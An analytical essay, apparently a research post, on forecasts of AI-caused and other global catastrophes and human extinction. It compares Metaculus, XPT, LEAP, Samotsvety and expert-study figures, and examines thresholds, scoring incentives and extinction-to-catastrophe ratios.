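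The difference can be much larger for individual causes. In mid-2025, Metaculus users gave a 22 percent chance that a catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to nuclear war, and a 10 percent chance that it would be due to climate change or geoengineering. Multiplying these by the 35 percent chance of any catastrophe gives 7.7 percent for nuclear war and 3.5 percent for climate. The weighted figures from September 2023 were 2.86 percent and 0.00 percent. Most of the gap probably comes from how Metaculus combines the answers. Opinions may also have changed over those two years, but probably not enough to raise the climate risk from almost zero to half the weighted AI figure.

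Besiroglu's track-record weighting is reasonable, but the weighted numbers may not be better than the unweighted ones. The essay concedes that these forecasters, like superforecasters, have proved their skill only over short periods.

### Totals left over from older tables

The text around Besiroglu's September 2023 table still contains statements about earlier data. It gives a 17 percent chance of at least one catastrophe and a 1.9 percent chance of near-extinction, assuming that the causes are independent. The table itself gives 12.2 and 3.7 percent. To get these, one multiplies the chances of avoiding each disaster and subtracts the result from one:

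P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The 1.9 percent matches the June 2022 figures. The 17 percent matches neither table, but it is close to the 18 percent that Besiroglu's essay reports for a catastrophe from any cause, so it may be a forecast for that question rather than a combination of the others.

The post also describes nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe. That was true in 2021, when *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gave each of them 4.18 percent and AI 3.99 percent, but AI led in both later tables. Besiroglu's claim that AI is "at least 5-times more likely" to cause near-extinction than all other causes combined is also out of date. It was right in June 2022, but by September 2023 AI was more than twelve times as likely.

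Besiroglu points out that independence is doubtful, because one catastrophe can lead to another. For near-extinction, adding up the probabilities of each cause gave 3.67 percent, and assuming independence gave 3.64 percent. Besiroglu guessed that the higher figure was closer, since a nuclear war might make biological warfare more likely. But if each cause keeps the same probability, a tendency for disasters to occur together lowers the total, because it raises the chance of avoiding all of them. The higher figure might still be closer, because a population that has just fallen by 95 percent has few people left for a second disaster to kill. The choice between the two figures hardly matters here, because the total could not be below the 2.6 percent for AI alone.

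### Why is the extinction forecast so much lower?

Metaculus also has a question directly about extinction, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). About 1,700 people have answered it, several times as many as have answered any question in the AI chain. According to an assessment by Arepo, Grilo and colleagues, the forecast was 2 percent on 4 March 2024. It was 0.3 percent in July 2025 and 1 percent that October.

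In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, Michael Dickens (2025) complained that Metaculus's forecasts seemed inconsistent. Dickens contrasted the 0.3 percent for extinction with two totals from the Ragnarök series for a population fall of more than 95 percent, which were 12.16 percent from the community and 3.66 percent from the weighted forecasts. The larger total is probably a mislabelled forecast of catastrophe. Combining the probabilities in Besiroglu's September 2023 catastrophe column, assuming the causes are independent, gives exactly 12.16 percent, while 3.66 percent is the sum of the near-extinction column.

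That still leaves a twelvefold gap between 3.66 and 0.3 percent. A commenter named skmmcj answered that the questions concern different events. By then the extinction forecast was 0.5 percent. The community gave a 35 percent chance of a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe from any cause, if one happened, would reduce the population by 95 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3.5 percent chance of near-extinction. The forecasts are therefore consistent if about one in seven of these near-extinction catastrophes (0.5 divided by 3.5) kills everyone.

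That explanation can be checked against the 22 percent chance that Metaculus users gave to extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million. Multiplying this by the 3.5 percent for near-extinction gives 0.8 percent for extinction, which lies between the July and October forecasts. The difference in definition can therefore account for the whole gap, although the 22 percent figure comes from only 44 people.

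The 2100 deadline explains much less. If AI causes human extinction before 2300, forecasters expect the last person to die in about 2046, with a displayed range of 2033 to 2084. They therefore think the extinction would probably happen before the deadline.

Two other forecasts are harder to reconcile. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (Aldred, 2024) asks about the years just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in October 2025 its 142 forecasters gave a 2 percent chance. That same month, the forecast on jzima's question about extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1 percent. If AGI arrives before 2095, any extinction within five years of it is also an extinction by 2100, so both forecasts could be right only if AGI had no more than about an even chance of arriving by 2095. But in mid-2026, on a question with 1,900 forecasters, the median forecast for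 the first general AI system was February 2033. Rounding may exaggerate the gap, but most of it presumably exists because 142 people answered one question and 1,700 answered the other. As a commenter on Besiroglu's post explained, community predictions on the same topic can be inconsistent because different users answer each question.

The 2 percent forecast on lbiii's question, about AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people, also exceeds the 1 percent for extinction. The two forecasts are consistent, since a few thousand people could survive. But together they imply that at least half of such disasters would leave someone alive in 2100, and it seems unlikely that many of the 76 people who answered had thought about that.

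The late-2025 answers in the Ragnarök series fit together quite well. Metaculus users gave a 27 percent chance that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred, and a 30 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95 percent of people. Multiplying these gives an 8.1 percent chance that a catastrophe would be a near-extinction caused by AI. The corresponding forecasts for nuclear war, 22 percent and 5 percent, add 1.1 percent. Together, AI and nuclear war account for 9.2 percentage points of the 10 percent chance that users gave to a catastrophe from any cause becoming a near-extinction. The October 2024 answers would have been inconsistent, since AI alone would have contributed 25 percent, unless the forecast for all causes was much higher then.

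However, the parallel questions don't all allow the same amount of time for a catastrophe to become a near-extinction. The Metaculus question about "other risks" resolves at the end of 2124, more than 23 years after the AI question, so even a catastrophe in 2099 would have the full 25 years.

A conditional forecast can seem to contradict other forecasts if it is read as unconditional. Arepo, Grilo and colleagues recorded a 48 percent chance that AGI would be developed by 2100 and would kill more than 95 percent of humans, but only a 36 percent chance that the population would fall by ten percent in any five years. The first event can't be more likely than the second, because killing more than 95 percent of humans would also cause a ten percent fall. The 48 percent was almost certainly the answer to the third question in the chain, which assumes that an AI catastrophe has happened.

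### Nobody collects points after extinction

Forecasters can expect to be scored on the extinction question only if humanity survives. One commenter on the question therefore suggested, half joking, that the best strategy was to enter the lowest probability allowed. Linch, commenting on Besiroglu's post, feared that some forecasters took such remarks seriously.

The scoring rules show how much they could gain. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, users can enter probabilities from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, and the "Baseline" score at any one moment runs from −897 to +99.9. Those limits follow from a logarithmic rule, in which *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

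score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

For the extinction question, it gives these scores:

| Probability of extinction entered | Score if humanity survives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | −897 |
| 1% | 98.6 | −564 |
| 30% | 48.5 | −74 |

If the scores for both outcomes mattered, forecasters would do best by entering what they believed. Someone who believed the chance of extinction was 30 percent but entered 0.1 percent would lose more than 200 points on average. Without the last column, which gives the score if extinction happens, the same entry gains 51 points. Someone who believes the chance is 1 percent would gain only 1.3 points by entering 0.1 percent. The incentive to understate the risk is therefore strongest for the people most worried about extinction, and if they acted on it, the median would fall.

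In reply to Linch, a commenter named Pablo argued that even these gains are almost worthless. Pablo estimated a 6 percent chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1 percent chance that a given user will be alive then, and a 15 percent chance that such a user would still care about the points. Together, these give a chance of roughly one in 10,000, so the 51 points would have an expected value of about 0.005 points. Linch thought users were somewhat more likely to live that long, but even a tenfold increase would leave so little reason to lie that any concern for accuracy would outweigh it.

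By Pablo's argument, forecasters also lose most of the reward for careful work. The XPT faced the same problem with its questions about 2100. Metaculus's other rewards don't help much. Its question series have no prize pool and award no medals, and its general accuracy medals are only for questions that open and close within a set period, such as two years. The remaining motives are curiosity, public spirit and the respect of other users. Linch, whom Dickens quotes, believed that a single comment by Linch had moved the community's estimates by about ten percent, which suggests that many forecasters had no settled view.

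Pablo acknowledged that shorter deadlines weaken this reply. Aldred's question closes in 2036, and if humanity survives until then, most of its forecasters should still be alive and may still care about their scores. Yet its 2 percent forecast is higher than the 1 percent for extinction by 2100, where the points are worth almost nothing. If people were lowering their answers mainly to win points, the 2036 forecast would more likely be the lower of the two.

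Any distortion should be smaller for the first question in the Ragnarök series. Most people would survive a catastrophe near the ten percent threshold, and Metaculus might still be running, so a forecaster who had entered 0.1 percent could be penalized. The third question is more vulnerable because it can be scored only after an AI catastrophe, and if it resolved yes, at most one person in twenty would be alive to see the result. A forecaster who cared only about points would answer the first question honestly and the third too low, which would make near-extinction look less likely, relative to catastrophe, than the forecaster believed.

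## How do forecasts change when the line is moved?

The Metaculus forecasts can't isolate the effect of a threshold, because different people answer each question. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies in which the same people forecast several outcomes. In LEAP's ninth survey, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 2 percent and the chance of a much smaller AI disaster by then at 62 percent. In the 2023 study of people who disagreed about AI risk, the two sides' forecasts differed by a factor of more than 150. The forecasts were within ten percentage points of each other when the question covered more outcomes and a longer period.

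### Ten percent of humanity

LEAP's ninth survey, from mid-2026, is the newest large study to use the ten percent threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says the risk differs roughly fivefold between the scenarios. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario. An AI that is still only a capable assistant in 2030 is unlikely to have killed 800 million people.

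The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' forecasts when no scenario is specified, which are 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. Weighting the answers in the table by a 25 percent chance of rapid progress and a 75 percent chance of slow progress would give almost exactly those figures, and 4 percent by 2100.

The experts probably don't think rapid progress is that likely, though. A month earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a 25 percent chance that, if they did, they would agree by 2039. This implies about a 20 percent chance of agreement by 2039. That forecast is for a system that has to excel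 only at non-physical work, while the rapid scenario includes physical work and must arrive nine years sooner. LEAP also has a moderate-progress scenario, and its risk probably makes up the difference.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. The median expert expected that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI could complete 80 percent of the time would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If progress continues to exceed expectations, the lower row of the table becomes more relevant.

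Even the forecast in that row is lower than the XPT's, whose AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent without assuming rapid progress. The two studies use nearly the same threshold, but LEAP recruits AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, while many of the XPT's volunteers had links to effective altruism. The choice of experts may therefore have changed the forecast more than a moderate shift in the threshold would.

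### AI's share of the risk

LEAP also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put its probability by 2100 at 15 percent. To find AI's share, the institute divided each person's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes, then took the median. For experts, the share was 67 percent in the rapid scenario and about 30 percent in the slow one. Calculating the share person by person avoids the error that affects the Metaculus products. In the rapid scenario, dividing the median forecasts, 10 percent by 15 percent, happens to give the same answer.

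These shares give a rough estimate of the risk from causes other than AI. If AI's 2 percent is 30 percent of the risk in the slow scenario, the total is just under 7 percent, which leaves nearly 5 percent for other causes. In the rapid scenario, the total is 15 percent and AI accounts for 10, which also leaves 5 percent. So the experts seem to think rapid AI progress would add a lot of risk from AI without changing the other risks much. But some may have counted a war or pandemic that AI made more likely as part of the AI risk.

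The institute's summary doesn't give superforecaster medians for the ten percent questions or describe any question about extinction. The survey therefore doesn't provide an extinction ratio, which is the forecast probability of extinction divided by the forecast probability of a catastrophe from the same cause by the same date.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

LEAP's lower threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which a single airliner crash could meet. The median expert put the chance of an event meeting this threshold by the end of 2050 at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent.

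At this threshold, the superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts, whereas in the XPT they had given much lower probabilities than the AI experts to both catastrophe and extinction. The public in the XPT's side survey put extinction from AI at 2 percent, above the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, but the public in LEAP thought the smaller disaster only half as likely as superforecasters did. The two studies are four years apart and used different samples, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that superforecasters gave low extinction forecasts because they doubt that AI's harm would reach most of humanity, not because they expect AI to be safe.

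Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, would come by 2035, and a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031. Since the experts put the chance of an event by 2050 at 62 percent, their forecasts imply about a 31 percent chance by 2035 and about a 16 percent chance by 2031.

For 2050, the experts' probability falls from 62 percent at the lower threshold to 2 percent at the ten percent threshold. The required death toll rises from 50 people to 820 million, a factor of about 16 million, while the probability falls by a factor of only 31. The frequency of past disasters fell much faster as death tolls rose. In Steinhardt's count, a disaster ten times as deadly was about a tenth as common. The $100 billion alternative can't explain the difference, because removing it would make the lower threshold harder to reach and bring the two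 probabilities even closer.

Steinhardt's curve covers only disasters that killed at least one percent of humanity, so it may not hold for small ones. But the forecasts make sense if the experts think an AI catastrophe would differ from an ordinary accident in more than scale. Besides infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, forecasters named military systems and, less often, transport accidents and deliberate misuse as causes of the smaller event. Few events of these kinds could kill 820 million people. Much of the 2 percent presumably comes from other scenarios, such as an AI that people can no longer control.

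Forecasters also disagreed about whether small disasters would prevent large ones. Some expected early accidents to lead governments to impose protections before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the first event that crosses the lower threshold would make one that crosses the higher threshold less likely. If accidents are instead a sign that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, and governments respond badly, the same event would be a reason to raise the forecast.

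### A million deaths

In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of several dangers would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The group's combined forecast for AI was about 10 percent. A million people are about 0.012 percent of humanity, so a threshold of ten percent of humanity is 820 times as high.

Six members gave forecasts for AI of 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent. The group combined them with a geometric mean of the odds, which gives low forecasts more influence than an ordinary average does. The median is 13 percent and the average is 17 percent.

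One forecaster's comment shows how they reached 40 percent. They saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. If it arrived, they thought AI had a 70 percent chance of causing a million deaths in a year, and if it didn't, a 20 percent chance:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

This forecaster counted wars fought with AI, and another wasn't sure whether to count them. Samotsvety's rules let one event count under several causes, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The same forecasters might have given much lower answers if the rules had required AI to be the principal cause, as the Ragnarök series does.

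Forecasters gave war a 23 percent chance of killing a million people in a year and natural pandemics a 22 percent chance, both more than twice the chance they gave AI. But in the XPT, superforecasters thought AI was more likely than a natural pandemic to kill a tenth of humanity and more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone. Together, these forecasts rank AI higher as the death toll rises. Wars and pandemics have killed millions of people several times in the past century, so forecasts for a million deaths put them well ahead of AI. Forecasters are less willing to believe that either would kill nearly everyone.

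For a newer MIT study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked 272 experts about 24 areas of AI risk. The experts judged that 18 had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The researchers' summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, defines such an outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85 percent.

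The risks are surely not independent, but even one of the highest-rated risks conflicts with LEAP's forecast. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts the chance of each of those at one in five. LEAP's experts gave only about 16 percent, over a similar period, to any AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Part of the difference may come from intangible harm, which LEAP's question leaves out. Losses from many separate incidents could also add up to $100 billion without any one event reaching that figure. LEAP's experts expect Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 even if AI progress is slow. If AI played a part in most of that fraud, it could cause $100 billion of losses within a few years.

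Under the study's definition, an outcome can be catastrophic even if nobody dies. Axios described the danger as "mass harm that could kill millions", which a reader could easily take as a forecast of deaths.

Comparing LEAP, Samotsvety and the MIT study mixes the effect of the threshold with differences between the respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) avoids this by using the same group of AI models for its weekly forecasts. The models can forecast risk for many deadlines and levels of severity without fatigue, and they also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. But they search the web before answering, so their forecasts may partly repeat published human forecasts.

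### Sceptics and worriers in 2023

The institute's earlier study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the XPT. They also recruited 11 worried specialists, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10 percent. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried specialist spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

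The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or the million-year collapse. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent during the project, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. By the end, the sceptics' highest forecast was 2 percent and the worried group's lowest was 2.4 percent, so the two groups' forecasts did not overlap.

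Some participants changed their forecasts because they reconsidered which outcomes counted. One worried participant lowered their forecast from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't quickly die out. A sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, partly because they realised that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. They then cut it to 0.2 percent after working out that an economy below $1 trillion would probably mean the death of at least 85 percent of humanity.

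New evidence seemed unlikely to close the gap between the groups. One of the best near-term questions the participants found concerned METR's tests for AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, one from each group, learning the answer was estimated to reduce a disagreement of 22.7 percentage points by only about one point on average. A yes would widen the gap, because the worried participant would become much more worried while the sceptic's view would barely change.

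Changing the question had a much larger effect. These are the medians for each version:

| What AI causes | Period | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people dead within five years | By 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Extinction, population below half its 2023 level, or very low well-being | By 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same three outcomes | By 3023 | 30% | 40% |

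When the question changed from existential catastrophe to the death of 60 percent of humanity, the sceptics' forecast became about eight times as high and the worried group's 1.6 times as high. The authors describe the two groups as closer on this question. They were closer in relative terms, as the worried group's forecast fell from 167 times the sceptics' to 32 times, but the gap in percentage points grew from about 20 to 31. One sceptic thought the difference shouldn't affect policy, because even a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die was far too high.

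### Wider outcomes or a longer period?

The study's best-known sign of agreement is the pair of forecasts in the last row, 30 and 40 percent. They cover more outcomes than the main question and run for a thousand years instead of 77. The forecasts for the wider outcomes by 2100 make it possible to separate the effects of these two changes.

Widening the outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline raised the sceptics' median from 0.12 to 7.6 percent, about a 63-fold increase, and the worried group's from 20 to 35 percent. The gap between them grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to 3023 then added about 22 points for the sceptics and only 5 for the worried group, which reduced the gap to 10 points. The longer period accounts for all of the convergence in percentage points, but the wider outcomes account for most of it when the gap is measured as a ratio.

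The study's fifth appendix breaks the forecasts for 2100 down further. Its categories don't overlap, so a future in which AI kills everyone can't also count as one in which AI halves the population:

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
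| Population falls below half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from human misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |

Low well-being accounted for 6.5 of the sceptics' 7.56 percentage points. Without the two low well-being rows, their total would be about 1 percent, close to their forecast for 60 percent of people dying. Lowering the casualty threshold raised the sceptics' forecast from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent, and most of the remaining increase came from harm that need not kill anyone. In the worried group, extinction still accounted for 15.5 of 23.5 points.

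"Very low well-being" meant that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2020–22 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7. The study gave a global surveillance state as its example of how human misuse could cause such a drop. The sceptics thought this more likely than the worried group did, perhaps because the worried group expected an AI disaster to go as far as extinction. The worried group was also more hopeful about the best case, giving a 38 percent chance that widely used, powerful AI would come with very high well-being, compared with 13.5 percent from the sceptics.

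The numbers in the breakdown are rough. The worried group's six medians add up to 23.5 percent, but the group gave 35 percent when asked about all six outcomes together. The authors also discarded one sceptic's answers on well-being because of a mistake in the question. Each group had 11 people, and the authors chose them because they disagreed, so the medians describe these participants and not experts or superforecasters in general.

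The longer period changed the sceptics' forecasts so much because they expected AI to become dangerous later. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, giving this median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the worried group. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that a few important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that people might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

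The forecasts by century show the difference clearly:

| When one of the bad outcomes occurs | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' first three medians add up to about 40 percent, but their answer to the last row leaves room for only 30, so their long-run forecasts are uncertain by at least about 10 percentage points. The contrast between the groups is larger than this error. The sceptics were less worried about AI in this century, but the medians imply that they see more risk in the next. If the world reaches 2100 without any of these outcomes, the implied chance of one in the following century is about 13 percent for the sceptics (12 divided by 92.4) and about 5 percent for the worried group (3 divided by 65).

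## What does the ratio of extinction to catastrophe forecasts mean?

The extinction ratio is a forecast of extinction divided by the matching forecast of catastrophe. It gives the chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, ends in extinction. For AI by 2100, the XPT's median forecasts give ratios of 18 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for AI experts. These ratios only loosely limit how many people would survive, because a catastrophe short of extinction could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to nearly everyone.

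The ratio follows from the definition of a conditional probability:

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction and catastrophe) ÷ P(catastrophe)

Every AI extinction is also an AI catastrophe, so "extinction and catastrophe" is the same event as extinction, and the formula becomes:

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) ÷ P(catastrophe)

The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were 2.13 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI and 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In 10,000 equally likely futures that match these medians, AI causes a catastrophe in 213. Extinction follows in 38 of those 213, or 18 percent, and at least 5,000 people survive in the other 175.

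The 18 percent may not apply to a particular catastrophe. For example, the 38 extinctions might all be cases in which an AI seized control and hunted people down, while the other 175 catastrophes might be famines after a power grid failure. Someone who knew the grid had failed would then put the chance of extinction close to zero. A future can also contain two AI catastrophes, such as one that kills a billion people in 2050 and another that kills everyone in 2090. Such cases make the ratio somewhat higher than the chance that a single catastrophe kills everyone.

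A high ratio also doesn't mean the risk is high. If better safety measures prevented 100 of the 175 milder catastrophes, the ratio would rise from 18 to 34 percent, even though fewer people would die and extinction would be no more likely.

### How AI compares with other dangers

These are the ratios for AI by 2100:

| Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
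| XPT AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| XPT top-scoring superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
| XPT top-scoring AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |
| Metaculus, weighted by track record, September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% (population down 95%) | 55% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% (a billion dead) | 5% | 100% |

The Metaculus ratio is for near-extinction, in which more than 95 percent of people die, rather than for extinction. Extinction would also meet that threshold, so those forecasters' extinction ratio could be at most 55 percent, and it could be far lower.

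Taken literally, the 100 percent from the Oxford conference would mean that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. But the ratio could be 100 percent even if few participants believed this. Suppose three people gave 2, 5 and 30 percent for a billion deaths and 0.1, 5 and 10 percent for extinction, respectively. Both medians would be 5 percent, but only one of the three would think that a billion deaths meant extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn that they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If people who thought extinction impossible left that column blank, the extinction median was too high, and so was the ratio. The survey is still useful for ranking the risks. Its ratios were 50 percent for nanotechnology weapons, 20 percent for engineered pandemics, 10 percent for nuclear war and 1 percent for natural pandemics, all below the one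 for AI.

The XPT's forecasts for other dangers, which Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report, also give lower ratios than its main forecasts for AI:

| Cause, by 2100 | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear war | Nuclear experts (13) | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
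| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Adding the forecasts for engineered and natural pathogens gives a ratio of about 0.7 percent for biological catastrophes. Superforecasters therefore thought that an AI catastrophe was almost ten times as likely to cause human extinction as a nuclear one, and more than 25 times as likely as a biological one. The experts' ratio for AI was less than four times the nuclear experts' ratio for nuclear war.

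The ratios also show that superforecasters and experts disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would kill everyone. The experts' forecast for extinction from AI was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. Their forecast for catastrophe was 5.6 times as high, but their ratio of extinction to catastrophe was only 1.4 times as high. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the 7.9-fold difference in the extinction forecasts.

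For nuclear war, by contrast, the difference in extinction forecasts came mostly from the ratio. The nuclear experts' forecast of extinction was 7.4 times the superforecasters', a very similar gap, but their forecast of catastrophe was only twice as high, while their ratio of extinction to catastrophe was 3.7 times as high. The institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

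The top-scoring superforecasters, the fifth who best predicted other people's answers, apparently saw AI as about as likely to cause a catastrophe as superforecasters in general did, but much less likely to kill everyone. Their catastrophe forecast was 1.82 percent, against 2.13 percent for all superforecasters, while their extinction forecast was less than a quarter of the larger group's. The 8 percent ratio for the top-scoring experts is weaker evidence. There were only five of them, and the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction may have come from different people, so possibly none of the five had a ratio near 8 percent.

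### Why does the ratio rise with the deadline?

The superforecasters' ratio for AI rises from 1 percent for 2030 to 4 percent for 2050 and 18 percent for 2100. Other ratios from the tournament follow different paths:

| Cause and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| AI, top-scoring superforecasters | 10% | 0.4% | 5% |
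| AI, top-scoring AI experts | 1% | 16% | 8% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear war, nuclear experts | 2% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes, superforecasters | 15% | 9% | 9% |

The forecast for each deadline also covers all the earlier years, which hides part of the rise in the ratio of extinction to catastrophe. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe grows by 1.40 percentage points and their probability of extinction by 0.35, so the ratio for that half-century alone is 25 percent.

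The ratio probably rises over time because the forecasters expected AI to become more capable. An AI of 2028 might crash a power grid or help someone make a virus, while an AI of 2090 might be able to kill people wherever they lived. The timing of the increases supports this explanation. The median AI expert expected advanced AI by 2046, and the experts' ratio rises most between 2030 and 2050. The median superforecaster expected it by 2060, and the superforecasters' ratio rises most between 2050 and 2100.

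However, the nuclear ratios also rise, about ninefold among superforecasters and more than threefold among nuclear experts, even though nuclear weapons can already destroy cities. Superforecasters didn't expect arsenals to grow much either, with a median forecast of 12,700 warheads worldwide in 2024 and 13,500 in 2040. Something other than growing technical power must be raising at least some of these ratios.

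The ratio of extinction to catastrophe forecasts may be lower for earlier deadlines because the last deaths could come long after the catastrophe, which puts some extinctions past the deadline. Suppose that extinction takes ten years and that AI catastrophes come at an even rate between the tournament's dates. The superforecasters' ratio for 2050 should then be about 58 percent of their ratio for 2100, but it is only 23 percent. To explain the whole difference, extinction would have to take about 17 years, and then no catastrophe that began after the tournament could cause extinction by 2030.

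Token answers better explain the very low ratios for 2030. The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by then were one in 100,000 from nuclear war and one in a million from AI, which are the sort of round numbers people choose when they mean "practically impossible". If the AI median had been one in 100,000, the ratio for AI would have been 10% instead of 1%.

The top-scoring superforecasters' ratios show how fragile such figures are. Taken as considered views, they imply that an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be more than twenty times as likely to cause human extinction as one by 2050. The 2030 ratio of 10 percent comes from dividing a median extinction forecast of one in a million by a median catastrophe forecast of one in 100,000. The whole group had the same extinction median, but its catastrophe median was ten times as high.

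The superforecasters' AI ratio rises between 2050 and 2100, probably because they believe later systems would be deadlier. If the forecasters tended to give higher ratios for later dates whatever the cause, the ratio for asteroids and other natural causes should rise too, but it falls and then levels off. The 1 percent figure for 2030 is too unreliable to support any conclusion about how an early AI catastrophe would end.

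### A ratio of medians can mislead

Dividing one group median by another doesn't give the ratio that a typical member of the group believes. Here are three imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 0.9% | 50% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 9 percent, but the median of the three people's own ratios is 50 percent. The 9 percent comes from dividing A's answer on extinction by B's answer on catastrophe, although A and B disagree completely about how an AI catastrophe would end.

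Dividing the averages gives another answer, 35 percent. Its advantage over the others is that the averages form a consistent set of beliefs that one person could hold. That person would put the chance of extinction at 35 percent if a catastrophe happened. This method gives more weight to forecasters who think a catastrophe is likely. C counts twenty times as much as A, which makes some sense, because C's forecast would have been more accurate than A's if a catastrophe happened. But this weighting also means that one person with an extreme forecast can dominate the result.

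The error could be very large in the real data. Suppose three forecasters gave these pairs of probabilities for catastrophe and extinction: 0.1 and 0.1 percent, 2.13 and 0.38 percent, and 50 and 50 percent. The medians would match the XPT superforecasters' medians, and dividing them would give 18 percent, even though two of the three forecasters thought any catastrophe would mean extinction. If the pairs were instead 1 and 0 percent, 2.13 and 0.38 percent, and 100 and 0.38 percent, the medians would be the same, but the median ratio would be below half a percent. The XPT's 88 superforecasters surely didn't answer in either pattern, but their typical ratio could still be well above or below 18 percent, given only their published medians.

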